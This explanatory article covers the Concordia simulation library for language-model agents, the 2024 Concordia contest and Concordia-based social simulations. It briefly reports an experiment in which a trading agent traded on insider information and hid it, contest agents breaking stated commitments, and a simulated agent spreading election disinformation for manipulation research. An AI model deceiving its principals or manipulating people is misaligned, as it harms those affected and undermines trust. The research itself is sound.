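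In the Prisoner's Dilemma scenario with seven cooperative bots, the agents that Qiu and colleagues trained with ranked policy memory averaged 10.56 points, more than any of their rivals. A year earlier, the developers' ordinary selfish A3C agents had averaged 30.9 in a scenario with the same description. In the scenario with seven stag hunters, the averages were about 14 and 34.2. The shorter training may account for the whole difference, and ranked policy memory might well have improved the developers' agents too. But the 402% gain is measured from a weak starting point, and readers can tell only because Qiu and colleagues also published some raw returns from unmodified scenarios.

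## How Concordia simulates a group of language-model agents

When a player in Melting Pot eats an apple, the program removes the apple from the map. Concordia's worlds, by contrast, are mostly text. The agents state in English what they are trying to do, and the game master, which also runs on a language model, writes down what happened. Only the few quantities that an experiment depends on, such as money or votes, are numbers in the program. A simulation goes wrong when the text and the numbers stop matching, which can happen at several points in a single turn.

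### What an agent remembers

An agent's long-term memory is a set of short texts about its experiences. Vezhnevets and colleagues took this design from the generative agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues presented earlier in 2023. Each text has a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so a program can search for the memories closest in meaning to a question.

The experimenter can give each agent an invented past. The language model first writes a life story from a few facts (such as age and gender), some personality traits and a description of the setting. It then turns the story into a series of memories from different ages. The traits can be plain phrases such as "very rude" or "slightly irritable". When they released Concordia, Vezhnevets and colleagues had not yet checked whether the agents behave according to their traits.

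The whole memory would be too long for a prompt, so the agent's components select from it. A component is a piece of code that keeps one short statement about the agent up to date, such as "Alice is at work". One might hold the agent's identity, another its plan and a third its recent observations. Many components search the memory and have the language model summarise the results. Others use ordinary code, such as a hunger component that can calculate an agent's hunger from the calories it has eaten and the time since its last meal. Components can also use each other's statements, so if Alice wants a lantern and finds the shop closed, her plan component can write a new plan that fits the same goal.

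Formally, component $i$ gets its new statement from

$$z^i_{t+1} \sim p\big(\cdot \mid f^i(\mathbf{z}_t, \mathbf{m}_t)\big).$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_t$ is the set of all the components' statements at step $t$, and $\mathbf{m}_t$ is the long-term memory, including the latest observations. The function $f^i$ turns them into a prompt for the language model $p$. The symbol $\sim$ means a random draw from the model's possible replies.

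The agent's action $a_t$ comes from a second draw:

$$a_t \sim p\big(\cdot \mid f^a(\mathbf{z}_t)\big).$$

In the simplest case, $f^a$ puts the statements one after another. A question follows, such as "What would Alice do in the next hour?" The model's reply is her action. Because the reply is sampled at random, Alice may act differently in a second run with the same prompt.

The second equation does not contain the memory $\mathbf{m}_t$, so a memory can influence an action only through a component. If Alice promised yesterday to save her money but no component retrieves that promise today, the promise does not affect what she does.

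### Appropriateness instead of reward

Vezhnevets and colleagues base their view of behaviour on the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, who hold that people generally act as though they were answering three questions: What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does such a person do here? In one example released with Concordia, each agent has exactly three components, one for each question. The agents are four friends in a snowed-in pub, two of whom are arguing about a crashed car.

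One of the two might describe the situation as a quarrel between old friends and himself as someone who hates scenes. Someone like that would probably offer to split the repair bill. An agent that maximised money would instead estimate what it would pay if it admitted fault, denied it or split the bill, and choose the cheapest option. March and Olsen call the first way of deciding the logic of appropriateness and the second the logic of consequence.

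Melting Pot's agents learn to maximise a reward, but a Concordia agent has no utility function. Instead, a language model continues a text about a certain person in a certain situation, and the continuation serves as the agent's decision. This is practical for researchers because game theory needs a payoff for every outcome before the analysis can start, and nobody knows what number to assign to a friendship. To simulate friends quarrelling in a pub with Concordia, a researcher only has to describe the friends and their quarrel.

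The contrast is less sharp in practice than in theory. Vezhnevets and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may look rational if it is prompted to behave like an economist. The library has also included ready-made "rational" agents since 2024. No reward shapes an agent during the simulation, but companies commonly use reinforcement learning to train the chat models that such agents run on, so the agents may favour certain kinds of answer from the start.

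An agent that acts appropriately can still cause harm. Vezhnevets and colleagues expressly leave open whether powerful agents of this kind would be safer than ones that choose actions by their consequences. They mention an experiment by other researchers in which a language-model agent, playing an employee of a trading firm, traded on insider information and then hid it.

### The game master

Concordia's game master has the same structure as an agent, with a long-term memory and components. Its components describe the world, such as where everyone is and who owns what. The game master keeps track of the world, decides the outcome of each action, determines what each player notices and updates the numbers measured in the experiment.

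When an agent attempts action $a_t$, the game master writes an event statement $e_t$, a sentence that settles what happened:

$$e_t \sim p\big(\cdot \mid f^e(\mathbf{z}_t), a_t\big).$$

In this equation and the next, $\mathbf{z}$ stands for the game master's components. The event statement goes into the game master's memory, the components update, and player $i$ receives an observation:

$$\mathbf{o}^i_{t+1} \sim p\big(\cdot \mid f^o(\mathbf{z}_{t+1})\big).$$

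A player who could not have noticed the event gets no observation of it. The formula has the same form for every player, but each component can show different players different things. For example, the component that tracks locations shows Alice her own location but not Bob's.

Vezhnevets and colleagues consider grounded variables the game master's most important responsibility. These are the quantities the experimenter wants the simulation to track exactly, such as money and goods in a business, votes in an election, or the number of lobsters left in a fishery. A component stores each variable in Python, updates it after relevant events, and states it in English for the game master's prompt.

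Components can also contain other kinds of simulation, such as equations for how the lobsters breed, as long as they output their results in words.

A game master can hand part of the story to a second game master with its own clock. In a simulated fishing village, the main game master might advance an hour at a time, and the second might take over with shorter steps whenever somebody goes fishing. Phones work similarly. If Alice uses hers to arrange a meeting, one call to the language model selects the app and the function, a second fills in details such as Bob's name, and ordinary code then adds the meeting to the calendar.

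### One turn: Alice tries to pay 15 coins

Suppose Alice has 10 coins and wants a lantern. Bob has 30 coins and is selling a lantern for 15. The experimenter has made coins and lanterns grounded variables. The turn follows the order used in the 2023 version of Concordia.

The game master first updates its components and sends Alice the parts that concern her: she is at Bob's stall and has 10 coins. These sentences go into her memory together with Bob's asking price, which she heard earlier. Her components then produce a prompt like this:

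> Alice is a cautious person who hates walking home in the dark. She plans to buy a lantern before sunset. Bob wants 15 coins for his lantern. Alice has 10 coins. What would Alice do next?

The model replies that Alice gives Bob 15 coins and takes the lantern. This is a natural way for the story to continue, though a careful model might have her haggle instead.

The game master's components now contribute statements: Alice has 10 coins and no lantern, and Bob has 30 coins and one lantern. The model works through a few intermediate questions, such as whether Alice can afford the lantern, before it writes the event statement. If it does this well, it writes that Alice reached for her purse, found only 10 coins and left the lantern with Bob.

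The component that tracks coins and lanterns then checks whether the event changed who holds what. It didn't, so Alice still has 10 coins and Bob still has 30. Alice learns that she is 5 coins short, Bob learns that she tried to pay, and each agent stores what it learned in memory. On her next turn, Alice's plan component may suggest offering 10 coins and some help at the stall.

Suppose the game master wrongly writes that Alice, who has 10 coins, paid 15 and took the lantern. The result depends on the code. If it simply subtracts, Alice ends up with −5 coins. If it stops at zero, she has 0 and Bob has 45, so the total has grown by 5. If it rejects the whole transaction, the totals stay correct, but the game master's memory still contains a sale. Alice may remember owning a lantern that the program lists as Bob's, and later prompts can contain both claims.

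Checking the payment before the ruling would be safer. The code needs to know the amount to do this, and if Alice answers in a free sentence, a language model has to extract it. Concordia also lets the experimenter ask for a number or a choice from a list. If asked how many coins she offers, Alice would answer 15, and a line of code could compare this with the 10 she has. The drawback is that Alice could no longer offer help at the stall unless someone had put that option on the list.

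### Where errors enter

| Step | What does the work | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The game master tells Alice what she has | Mostly code | An outdated value |
| Her components update | Mostly the language model | The summary leaves out the price |
| She decides what to do | The language model | She forgets her budget or acts out of character |
| The game master rules on the payment | The language model | It accepts an impossible payment |
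| The coins change hands | The language model interprets the event, code does the arithmetic | A misread amount, or no check for negative balances |
| Alice and Bob learn the result | The language model, code or both | Somebody learns a secret |

The project's release notes contain examples of both kinds of error. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia* (2025), a copy of the older notes on a site that catalogues open-source software, a bug occasionally caused memories to be lost until June 2024. A few months later, the developers rewrote the game master's prompt to make it equivocate less. Presumably the game master had been writing events that left open whether an action had succeeded. The developers also added an option, off by default, that prevents the number of items people own from increasing. This would suit a story in which people only spend money.

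Later errors in Concordia could have distorted experiments on cooperation. Google DeepMind's *Releases* (2026) describes two. In one, the memory kept a single copy of identical actions from different rounds, so the game master could end up using old data. This could affect a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where players often make the same choice many times in a row. In the other, a common acting component recorded 0 whenever it could not read an agent's answer as a number. A garbled reply about how much to give to a common fund would have looked like a refusal to contribute. The developers fixed both errors early in 2026.

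Even rare bad rulings add up. Five agents acting for twenty steps take 100 turns. If the game master rules correctly 99% of the time, and each ruling is independent of the others, the chance that a run has no bad ruling at all is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

The 99% figure is invented, and the real one will depend on the model and the scenario. The project's PyPI page, *Concordia*, says that the quality of the results depends on the chosen model. Errors also aren't independent in practice, because a false event stays in memory and can influence later turns.

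A researcher who repeats an old experiment with a newer version of the Concordia library may get different behaviour from the same agents. In October 2024, the developers changed a memory component that many agents used so that it no longer favoured recent or important memories, and warned that the agents' behaviour might change. In January 2026, they raised the default sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's replies, from 0.5 to 1.0.

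The program can store every prompt and reply as text, which helps an auditor trace errors. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest that an auditor who finds a bad action should first check whether it was reasonable given the text from the agent's components. Suppose Alice has 10 coins and makes a mistake about how many she has. If her prompt included the correct number, the model made the error. If the prompt left it out, the error lies in her components. The same method works for the game master. Such checks can show which call to the model went wrong, but not what inside the model produced the reply.

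### Entities, components and engines

In July 2025, Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues presented a redesigned Concordia in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, borrowing its structure from video game engines such as Unity. Everything that acts is an entity, which is little more than a name and a collection of components. A company or a court can also be an entity, with components for its accounts or its proceedings.

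The game master is now an entity like the others, so researchers can change how it makes rulings by swapping its components, just as they would to change Alice's personality. Simulations no longer need a clock, which suits games that only have rounds.

An entity responds to two calls, *observe* and *act*. When it has to act, all its context components prepare their statements at the same time. Its single acting component combines these statements and decides what to do, and the context components can then react to the decision. A researcher can replace the acting component without changing the rest of the entity. For example, Alice could keep her memories, identity and plan while a simple rule, such as paying the asking price whenever she can afford it, makes her decisions. Comparing the two versions of Alice would show what the language model's decisions add.

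An engine determines who acts when. With the sequential engine, agents take turns, in a fixed order or one chosen by the game master. With the simultaneous engine, all agents act in the same step, like traders submitting sealed bids. The paper also describes an asynchronous mode, in which agents act whenever they like, as people do on social media. Google DeepMind's release notes for version 2.0 list only the sequential and simultaneous engines. The asynchronous engine was added in March 2026.

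The redesign also separates the work of engineers, who write components, from that of designers, who combine them into scenarios. Designers can start with prefabs, which are ready-made sets of components. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google DeepMind releases Concordia library v2.0* (2025), users can set up complex scenarios without writing new code.

Writing a Concordia scenario takes a good deal of programming. United Nations University counted 1,100 to 1,300 lines of Python in the standard examples with two to four agents, and up to 1,600 in those with a custom game master and payoffs. The university has some interest in a high count, since it offers a web-based builder that replaces the code with a form.

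### Evaluationists, Dramatists and Simulationists

Vezhnevets and colleagues also classify users by what they want from such a system, adapting a scheme by Ron Edwards, a designer of tabletop role-playing games. Edwards distinguished players who want a fair challenge, a good story or a consistent imaginary world. The corresponding users of Concordia are the Evaluationist, the Dramatist and the Simulationist.

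The Evaluationist, the Dramatist and the Simulationist would each want a different ruling on Alice's 15 coins. The Evaluationist compares AI systems and needs every agent to face the same rules, so the payment has to fail every time, preferably because code rejects it. The 2024 Concordia contest was a test of this kind. The Dramatist might let Bob hand over the lantern in return for a favour he names later. The Simulationist wants to know what would happen at a real market, where Bob might sell on credit to a regular customer and refuse a stranger. Even a realistic setting does not show how closely simulated people match real ones.

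The classification describes what a user wants from a particular scenario, and one person may want different things from different scenarios. Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that a single scenario can't serve all three aims equally well. For example, a Dramatist's game master could tell the villain what will happen in the third act, which would make a comparison between agents unfair. Some people use Concordia to produce training data for other AI systems. Vezhnevets and colleagues classify this use by the data's purpose, so producing examples to improve a model's fiction belongs with the Dramatist.

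The paper argues for a design and reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how well a game master keeps to its role. This matters most to Evaluationists. Language models have learned from many stories, in which determined characters often get what they want. If the game master has a similar tendency, agents that describe their actions vividly or confidently could do better than their strategy deserves. An Evaluationist could test for this by giving the game master the same action in plain and vivid words and comparing the rulings.

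### Releases since the redesign

Version 2.1, released in August 2025, added a marketplace component that handles trade between buyers and sellers. It also used simple text editing to do some of the work the language model had done in delivering observations. By the March 2026 version, users could turn off model-written observations altogether and leave that work to code, because the model's observations could leak information to players who should not have it.

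Version 2.4 of Concordia, released on 6 March 2026, added agents that can produce images as well as text, and an interface that lets a researcher pause a simulation, inspect it and change an agent's state. It is the newest release in Google DeepMind's notes.

Concordia's asynchronous engine makes the game master responsible for preventing conflicts between simultaneous actions. If two customers buy Bob's last lantern at the same moment, two parts of the program may both find one lantern in stock before either has subtracted it, and both sales go through. A lock prevents this by making one part wait for the other. The developers removed the engine's own lock during development, so a designer who writes a new game master for this engine has to handle timing as well as the story.

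Outside developers have started to build on the library. United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026) announces the release of the code for its web-based builder, which runs on version 2.4 with two small changes to the game master. The builder comes with 38 scenario templates and can automatically vary the temperature across a batch of runs, which helps show how much a result depends on chance.

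Users can define grounded variables, such as morale or a budget, and after a run the builder can have a language model reconstruct their history from the text of the log. The reconstruction might show Alice with no coins because she paid in the story, even if the program never took any from her. A chart made this way shows the model's interpretation of the story, which may differ from the numbers the simulation kept.

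## The 2024 Concordia contest

The organisers of the Melting Pot contest returned to NeurIPS in 2024 with a contest for language-model agents. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, 197 people took part and made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered the final evaluation. Agents scored an average of 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best entry in the first round fell behind in the play-off.

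Entrants had to build an agent that could play the part of a person in a group that included strangers, according to CBMM's *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024* (2024), an announcement by a research centre at MIT. They submitted only a scaffold, and every scaffold ran on the same language model, the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Smith and colleagues write an agent's policy as

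$$\pi = \text{LLM}\big(f(o)\big),$$

where $o$ is what the agent observes and $f$ is the scaffold. Besides writing the prompt, a scaffold can do arithmetic or call the model several times before it acts. The rules limited the number of calls per step and banned outside tools and data.

All teams used the same model, so none could gain an advantage by paying for a stronger one, and differences in score had to come from the scaffolds. The organisers chose Gemma 2 over Llama and Mistral models because it performed best for its cost.

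Entrants worked behind what Smith and colleagues call a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's term for choosing a society's rules without knowing one's own place in it. They knew the five kinds of setting and could submit an agent once a day for scoring on public scenarios, but they did not know the 14 scenarios of the final evaluation or the co-players in them. Concordia also gave each copy of an agent its own life history and personality, so the same agent might have to play a timid apple seller in one run and a stubborn village elder in another.

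### Five settings

The final evaluation used the same five settings as the public scenarios, but with different times, places and numbers of players. The organisers tagged each setting in advance with the skills they thought it required.

| Setting | Situation | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Pub coordination | Friends choose where to meet. Each has a favourite pub, and a pub may close without everyone knowing. | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
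| Haggling | Two to four merchants bargain over the price of fruit for several rounds. | Negotiation, calculation |
| State formation | The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to win over influential people at home. | Negotiation, persuasion |
| Labour collective action | Workers decide each day whether to strike for higher wages or go to work. | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
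| Reality show | Contestants play rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt, and talk before they choose. | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, convention following |

NeurIPS's *The Concordia Contest* lists different skills, including promise-keeping, reciprocity, partner choice and compromise. None of these four became a tag, so the results don't measure them separately.

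Smith and colleagues describe the payoffs only in words, so the numbers in this example of a strike are invented. Five workers each earn 3 coins for a day of work and nothing for a day on strike. If at least four strike on the same day, the boss raises the wage to 5 coins from the next day. The table shows what each worker has after ten days if the only strike is on the first day.

| Strikers on day one | Each striker | Each non-striker |
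|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30 |
| Three | 27 | 30 |
| Four | 45 | 48 |
| All five | 45 | – |

If exactly three of the others strike, a worker gains 15 coins by joining them. In every other case, joining costs 3 coins, because the strike either fails anyway or would have succeeded without the extra striker. A worker who wants the raise therefore has to persuade enough colleagues to strike, then trust them to keep their word the next morning.

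### Scoring by mutual gain

The winners of the 2023 contest had raised their scores by removing harmless bots. The 2024 organisers tried to prevent this by choosing settings where agents can gain only if others gain too, so that an agent's own return measures how well it cooperates. They also avoided comparing one character's welfare with another's, for example a pleasant evening at the pub for one with a few coins for another.

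Whether a setting meets this condition depends on the co-players. If three of the other four workers always strike on the first day, the agent under test gets 45 coins by striking and 30 by working, so its return measures cooperation well. If all four others strike, the agent gets 48 by working and 45 by striking, so free-riding earns the higher score.

Smith and colleagues say they designed most combinations of setting and co-players to meet the condition. They also included some uncooperative co-players in the final evaluation and acknowledge that the test scenarios contained several opportunities to exploit irrational behaviour. An agent could have scored highly in those scenarios by exploiting others or by avoiding being exploited.

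The paper also describes the score in two ways. In its theoretical part, the score depends on the proportion of agents that play cooperative strategies together. In its account of the contest, the score comes from the agent's own return, and a language model turns the outcomes into numbers. The two can differ. If four of five agents strike, the proportion is 80% for everyone, but the free rider has the highest return.

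An agent that cooperates whatever its partners do could score well under this design. Suppose an agent plays ten strike scenarios. In nine, three other workers strike with it, and in the tenth nobody ever does. An agent that strikes on the first day and gives up if the strike fails averages

$$\frac{9 \times 45 + 27}{10} = 43.2$$

coins. One that stubbornly keeps striking until it gets the raise averages 40.5, and one that never strikes averages 30. The stubborn agent loses everything in the tenth scenario, but still finishes close to the sensible one and far ahead of the selfish one.

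The organisers could have measured this by ranking an agent that always cooperates, but the only baseline in the published ranking is rational_agent. One entry, FairAltruisticV2, came 21st out of 26, which might suggest that generosity alone was not enough, but the paper does not describe how that agent worked.

### Elo ratings

The organisers ranked the agents by Elo rating, a system from chess. The settings vary at random, so a raw score of 20 in one is not comparable with 20 in another, but it is possible to count how often one agent does better than another. On the usual scale, agent $A$ with rating $R_A$ should beat agent $B$ with rating $R_B$ with probability

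$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

After each comparison, the rating changes to

$$R_A + K(S_A - E_A),$$

where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets how fast ratings move. The eventual winner, cgcal, had 1564 points after the first round and rational_agent had 1477. The formula gives cgcal a 62% chance of doing better. With $K = 32$, a common value in chess, cgcal would gain 12 points if it did and lose 20 if it did not.

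The 26 agents' first-round ratings were close, ranging from 1412 to 1588 points, so the best agent should outscore the worst only about 73% of the time.

Elo also ignores the size of a win. Suppose one agent scores 0.41 in three scenarios and 0 in a fourth, while another scores 0.40 in the same three and 0.90 in the fourth. The first agent wins three of the four comparisons, although its average is 0.31 and the other's is 0.53. Some entrants complained that the ratings did not always match their idea of cooperation.

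### The first round and the cross-play round

The five highest-rated entries and rational_agent went on to a cross-play round, where they interacted with one another as well as with the organisers' bots. Smith and colleagues recomputed both rounds with other methods, most borrowed from voting theory. Copeland's method counts how many rivals an agent beats in a majority of comparisons. Ranked Pairs accepts the clearest majorities first and skips any that contradict them. The maximal lotteries method selects an agent, or a random mixture of agents, that no rival beats by a majority. Another method, which Smith and colleagues call experimental, treats every run of a scenario as a separate election instead of averaging the runs.

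| Agent | Elo | Maximal lotteries | Copeland | Ranked Pairs | Run by run | Cross-play, Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 13 | 1 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| v2v_agent | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 9 | – |
| rational_agent | 16 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 17 | 5 |

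(Where agents tied, the table keeps the order in the paper.)

In the cross-play round, every ranking method put cgcal first, fluffyagent second and loss_aversion_agent third. In the first round, the top three changed with the method, and cgcal's place ranged from second to thirteenth. Smith and colleagues' statement that the same three agents came out on top with every method therefore holds for the cross-play round but not the first. With Copeland's method, v2v_agent would have reached the final instead of super_agent.

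Megamind led the first round but had the lowest Elo rating in the cross-play round, 26 points below the baseline. The voting methods ranked it fourth in that round, ahead of super_agent and the baseline. The rankings can differ because Copeland's method counts only who wins each pairing, while heavy losses to the top three also lower an Elo rating.

The five finalists' order in the final was closer to the reverse of their first-round order than to a repeat of it, with a rank correlation of −0.5. Only 26 points had separated first from fifth in the first round, which corresponds to a 54% chance of the first beating the fifth, so much of the change could be luck. The first round separated strong agents from weak ones fairly consistently, but it poorly predicted which of the strong ones would do best with one another.

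Fifteen of the 25 entries had a higher Elo rating than rational_agent. When Smith and colleagues fitted a statistical model that accounted for differences between scenarios, only five entries were clearly better than rational_agent. Most of the others were about as good or significantly worse.

### Negotiation, persuasion and norm enforcement

To calculate the average score of 0.426, Smith and colleagues rescaled the scores in each scenario so that the theoretical minimum was 0 and the maximum was 1. The agents averaged less than half of the maximum in most scenarios, more than half in several, and almost 90% in one.

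The published standard error of the average, 0.005, reflects how precisely the organisers measured these scenarios and leaves out the uncertainty about how well agents would do in others. If the scenarios' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, the standard error from having only 14 scenarios would be $0.2/\sqrt{14} \approx 0.05$, about ten times as large.

A low score does not always mean poor play, either. In the strike example, a worker can earn at most 48 coins. If an agent's colleagues never strike, its best option is to work every day and earn 30 coins in total, which would score 0.63 if the scale did not take the co-players into account.

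Smith and colleagues report that some agents had moderate success in negotiation but struggled with persuasion and with enforcing norms. One would expect this difference because haggling requires only one other person to agree, and any price between the seller's cost and the buyer's resale price benefits both. In the strike, an agent has to persuade several people, each of whom would rather let the others strike. Enforcing a norm adds another free-rider problem. The worker who stays at work ends up with 48 coins against the strikers' 45, and the strikers would like somebody to confront that worker, but each would rather leave it to someone else.

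Entrants also found that their agents often didn't do what they said they would. An agent that agrees to strike and then goes to work undermines the strike, even if everyone found the argument for it convincing.

The statistical evidence for the difference is weaker. Smith and colleagues estimated that the tags for persuasion, convention following, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour and coordination each lowered the average agent's score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The drop for negotiation doesn't fit well with the claim of moderate success. Perhaps agents did fairly well at haggling but badly at state formation, which also has the negotiation tag.

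The effects of the tags are also hard to separate. Haggling is the only setting without the persuasion tag, so the estimated effect of persuasion largely measures how haggling differs from the other four settings. Only the pub setting has the coordination tag, and only the reality show has the convention-following tag. Unless scenarios from the same setting had different tags, five settings are too few to estimate separate effects for eight tags, and the model's estimates depend partly on its starting assumptions. The organisers fixed the tags before the contest, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

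They also estimated ability profiles with the method from the 2023 contest. The top agents differed from rational_agent mainly in persuasion, and the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. The paper shows profiles only for agents whose scores the method predicted reasonably well. For some of the others, no method predicted scores better than the agent's own average did.

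### What the leading scaffolds did

The descriptions of the scaffolds come from the entrants. Taehun Cha, a doctoral student at Korea University, won with cgcal, which looks for common ground among the other agents and tracks its own expected profit. In the strike, such an agent might identify the raise as a shared goal and consider that striking is worthwhile only if enough others join.

Avinaash Anand K's fluffyagent came second. It first builds a structured picture of the situation and the other agents from limited observations. It then reasons about this picture using a prompt that tells the model to act as a trusted adviser who knows game theory, and combines all of this to choose an action. Hyeonggeun Yun's loss_aversion_agent came third. It gives every possible action a loss score from 0 to 10 and picks the one with the lowest expected loss. The idea comes from the finding in behavioural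 economics that people typically mind a loss more than they value an equal gain.

Caution was common among the top-ranked agents. Super_agent used a fixed risk-averse strategy for each scenario, and best_option_agent, sixth after the first round, chose actions that reduced risk. This makes sense, since the organisers told entrants to cooperate while minimising irrational losses. An agent that avoids losses will also tend to accept a modest deal instead of risking getting nothing by holding out for a better one.

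Megamind's designers thought that no single strategy suits every partner, so the agent reads the history of the interaction and picks one of several expert personalities to respond with. This may have worked well with the organisers' bots, which had recognisable types such as naive altruists, stubborn players and conditional cooperators, but less well with the other finalists.

Some entrants tried to recognise their own side, as the leading teams had done in 2023. Sherlock, which finished 23rd, looked for copies of itself and changed strategy depending on whether it found any. Secret_AIgent, which finished 20th, had a similar mechanism. Recognition is probably harder in Concordia than in Melting Pot, because every copy has a different name, history and personality, and a small language model may not follow a code reliably.

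Empathy and elaborate structure did not guarantee success. J7_se7en, which worked through layers of questions about emotions, social standing and group dynamics, came last in the first round. *Concordia Contest Neurips 2024* (2025) documents the code of a scaffold that appears to be GEM_NegotiatorReputationFinal, which finished 14th by Elo, only two places above rational_agent. The scaffold retrieves the ten most relevant memories, tracks how trustworthy each of the others has been, lists the available options and asks the model for the best one. It also includes a long set of negotiation techniques.

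Twenty teams answered a survey after the contest. Teams that had tried other core ideas before settling on one had an average rank of 10.4, compared with 22.0 for those that had not. Teams that rated themselves as good programmers also ranked higher, while those that reported more experience with language models tended to rank lower. These patterns are weak evidence at most, because so few teams responded and they rated their own skills.

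### How much the model and the game master matter

Every entry ran on one small model, Gemma 2, so the contest could compare scaffolds but not measure how much their success depended on the model. Smith and colleagues attribute many failures to Gemma 2, such as agents losing track of their goals or producing meaningless output. A scaffold that keeps restating an agent's goal may help Gemma 2 but be useless with a stronger model. The organisers also changed the evaluation model partway through the contest, which disrupted the entrants' baselines. Fourteen of the twenty teams surveyed said a lack of computing power had held them back.

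The game master and the language model that assigned the scores are also sources of error. If they make the same mistakes with every agent, the ranking may still be right even though the scores are wrong, but mistakes that favour some agents over others can also change the ranking. Smith and colleagues do not report a test that would distinguish these cases, such as having a second model score the same recorded simulations and checking whether the ranking changes.

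One example shows how a language model can misjudge cooperation. Smith and colleagues had a language model summarise and rate the agents' behaviour from their logs, separately from the contest scores. In a haggling scenario, a seller named Maeve says she paid 2 coins for each of her apples. She offers to sell them for 1.5 coins each, then for 1.25. At that price she would lose 0.75 coins per apple, unless she was lying about what they cost her. The summary praises her flexibility, patience and cooperative intent, and calls the agreement pragmatic.

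The contest was supposed to reward mutual gain, and a merchant who sells at a loss has not gained. In another log, a merchant named Ivy fails to reach a deal, but the summary still describes her as having strong interpersonal skills. Smith and colleagues report that these ratings correlated with higher returns, so they are of some use. But a model that reads only the conversation can rate a polite agent as a good cooperator even when it gives away too much.

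Several entrants said their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that the low final scores may reflect scaffolds tuned too closely to the public scenarios rather than a limit on how well language models can cooperate. They also point out that 14 text-only scenarios cover a small part of the situations in which agents may need to cooperate, and leave out gestures, images and other forms of communication.

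No later edition of the contest or re-run of its entries with newer models appears to have been published by October 2026. Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, so the average of 0.426 is a poor estimate of what current agents can do. A re-run would be feasible because the organisers released the entrants' code and the contest used a fixed version of the library, 1.8.9. If cgcal, fluffyagent and loss_aversion_agent still came out ahead with a much stronger model, their success would be mostly due to their designs, but if rational_agent caught up with them, the winning scaffolds had mostly compensated for Gemma 2's weaknesses.

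## Social simulations run in Concordia, and how far they match people

The 2024 contest compared agents with one another. Other researchers use Concordia's agents as stand-ins for people, such as voters in a small town or volunteers in a psychology experiment. They can simulate a disinformation campaign in an afternoon, whereas running one on a real town would be unethical. The results are useful only if real people would behave roughly the same way.

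So far, the simulations have matched people most closely when replicating published psychology experiments. The agents often reproduce the direction of the human result, but usually only after researchers have adjusted the agents or the experiment to get it. The simulations have also produced new predictions, which researchers have not yet tested on people.

### The developers' standard of proof

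When Vezhnevets and colleagues released Concordia, they wrote that the field's highest priority should be to find out when simulated results carry over to real life. They treat each result as a prediction. For example, if simulated villagers share more once they can gossip, the prediction is that real villagers will too.

The best evidence for a simulation's prediction is a test on people, using data that could not have influenced the language model or how the researchers set up the simulation. If researchers adjust their agents until they match an experiment, they can't use the same experiment to check the agents.

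Such data are often hard to get, and collecting them would sometimes be unethical, so Vezhnevets and colleagues also recommend other checks. One is algorithmic fidelity, a term from Lisa Argyle and colleagues for how well a language model answers like the members of a particular group when researchers give it a member's background. Researchers have to measure fidelity again for each question, because a model might predict well how retired farmers vote but badly how they would divide an inheritance.

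Researchers can also compare models, since showing that one simulation is more trustworthy than another is much easier than showing that either is trustworthy. They can check robustness by rewording the prompts and changing incidental details, because language models often react to small differences in wording. A result that survives these changes can still be wrong about people, so these checks cannot replace a human test. Vezhnevets and colleagues also advise keeping modelling choices few and general, because complicated models tend to fail in new situations.

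Agreement with existing theory is weaker evidence. A simulated market in which agents buy less as prices rise matches economics textbooks, but the language model was probably trained on those textbooks. The amount of evidence a simulation needs depends on its use. A researcher choosing which experiment to run next needs less than a government choosing a policy.

### An election and an economy

In *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation*, Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues (2024) connected Concordia to a working server of Mastodon, an open-source social network where users post short messages and follow one another. They wanted a place to test defences against AI-driven manipulation. Their agents live in Storhampton, an invented town about to elect a mayor. The candidates are Bill, who promises tax breaks for local industry, and Bradley, who promises stricter environmental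 rules and larger social programmes. The simulation covers one day in half-hour steps, and at each step the researchers ask the agents whom they would vote for and how much they like each candidate.

Three versions of the town ran on GPT-4o-mini, each with 20 agents and again with 100. In the control version, voters want to have a good day and vote. Bradley started with a clear lead, which disappeared during the day. In the second version, the voters "don't care about the environment, only about having a stable job", and Bill led from the start, unsurprisingly given that instruction. In the third, a single agent named Glenn tries to win votes for Bill with disinformation. With 20 agents, Bradley's lead had almost disappeared after five steps, but with 100 the vote went much as it did in the control.

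Puelma Touzel and colleagues suggest that a larger town dilutes the influence of one manipulator, but chance is another possible explanation. They appear to have run each version once at each size, and Bradley also lost his lead without Glenn, though more slowly. In a town of 20, one voter changing sides moves the result by 5 percentage points. A simulated day with 20 agents cost about $10, so ten runs of each version would have cost about $300 and shown how much the results vary by chance.

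The study contains no human data on how such an election would go. By the developers' standard, it demonstrates a tool and is not yet evidence about elections, which is roughly how Puelma Touzel and colleagues present it. They made one robustness check, replacing the agents' random personality scores with value scores from real survey respondents of the same age and gender, and the results looked similar.

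The language model is a bigger worry. Other researchers have often found that such models lean left, and Puelma Touzel and colleagues think this may explain Bradley's early lead. If so, the lead that Glenn seemed to erode came from GPT-4o-mini's bias, and real voters in such a town might never have given Bradley that lead.

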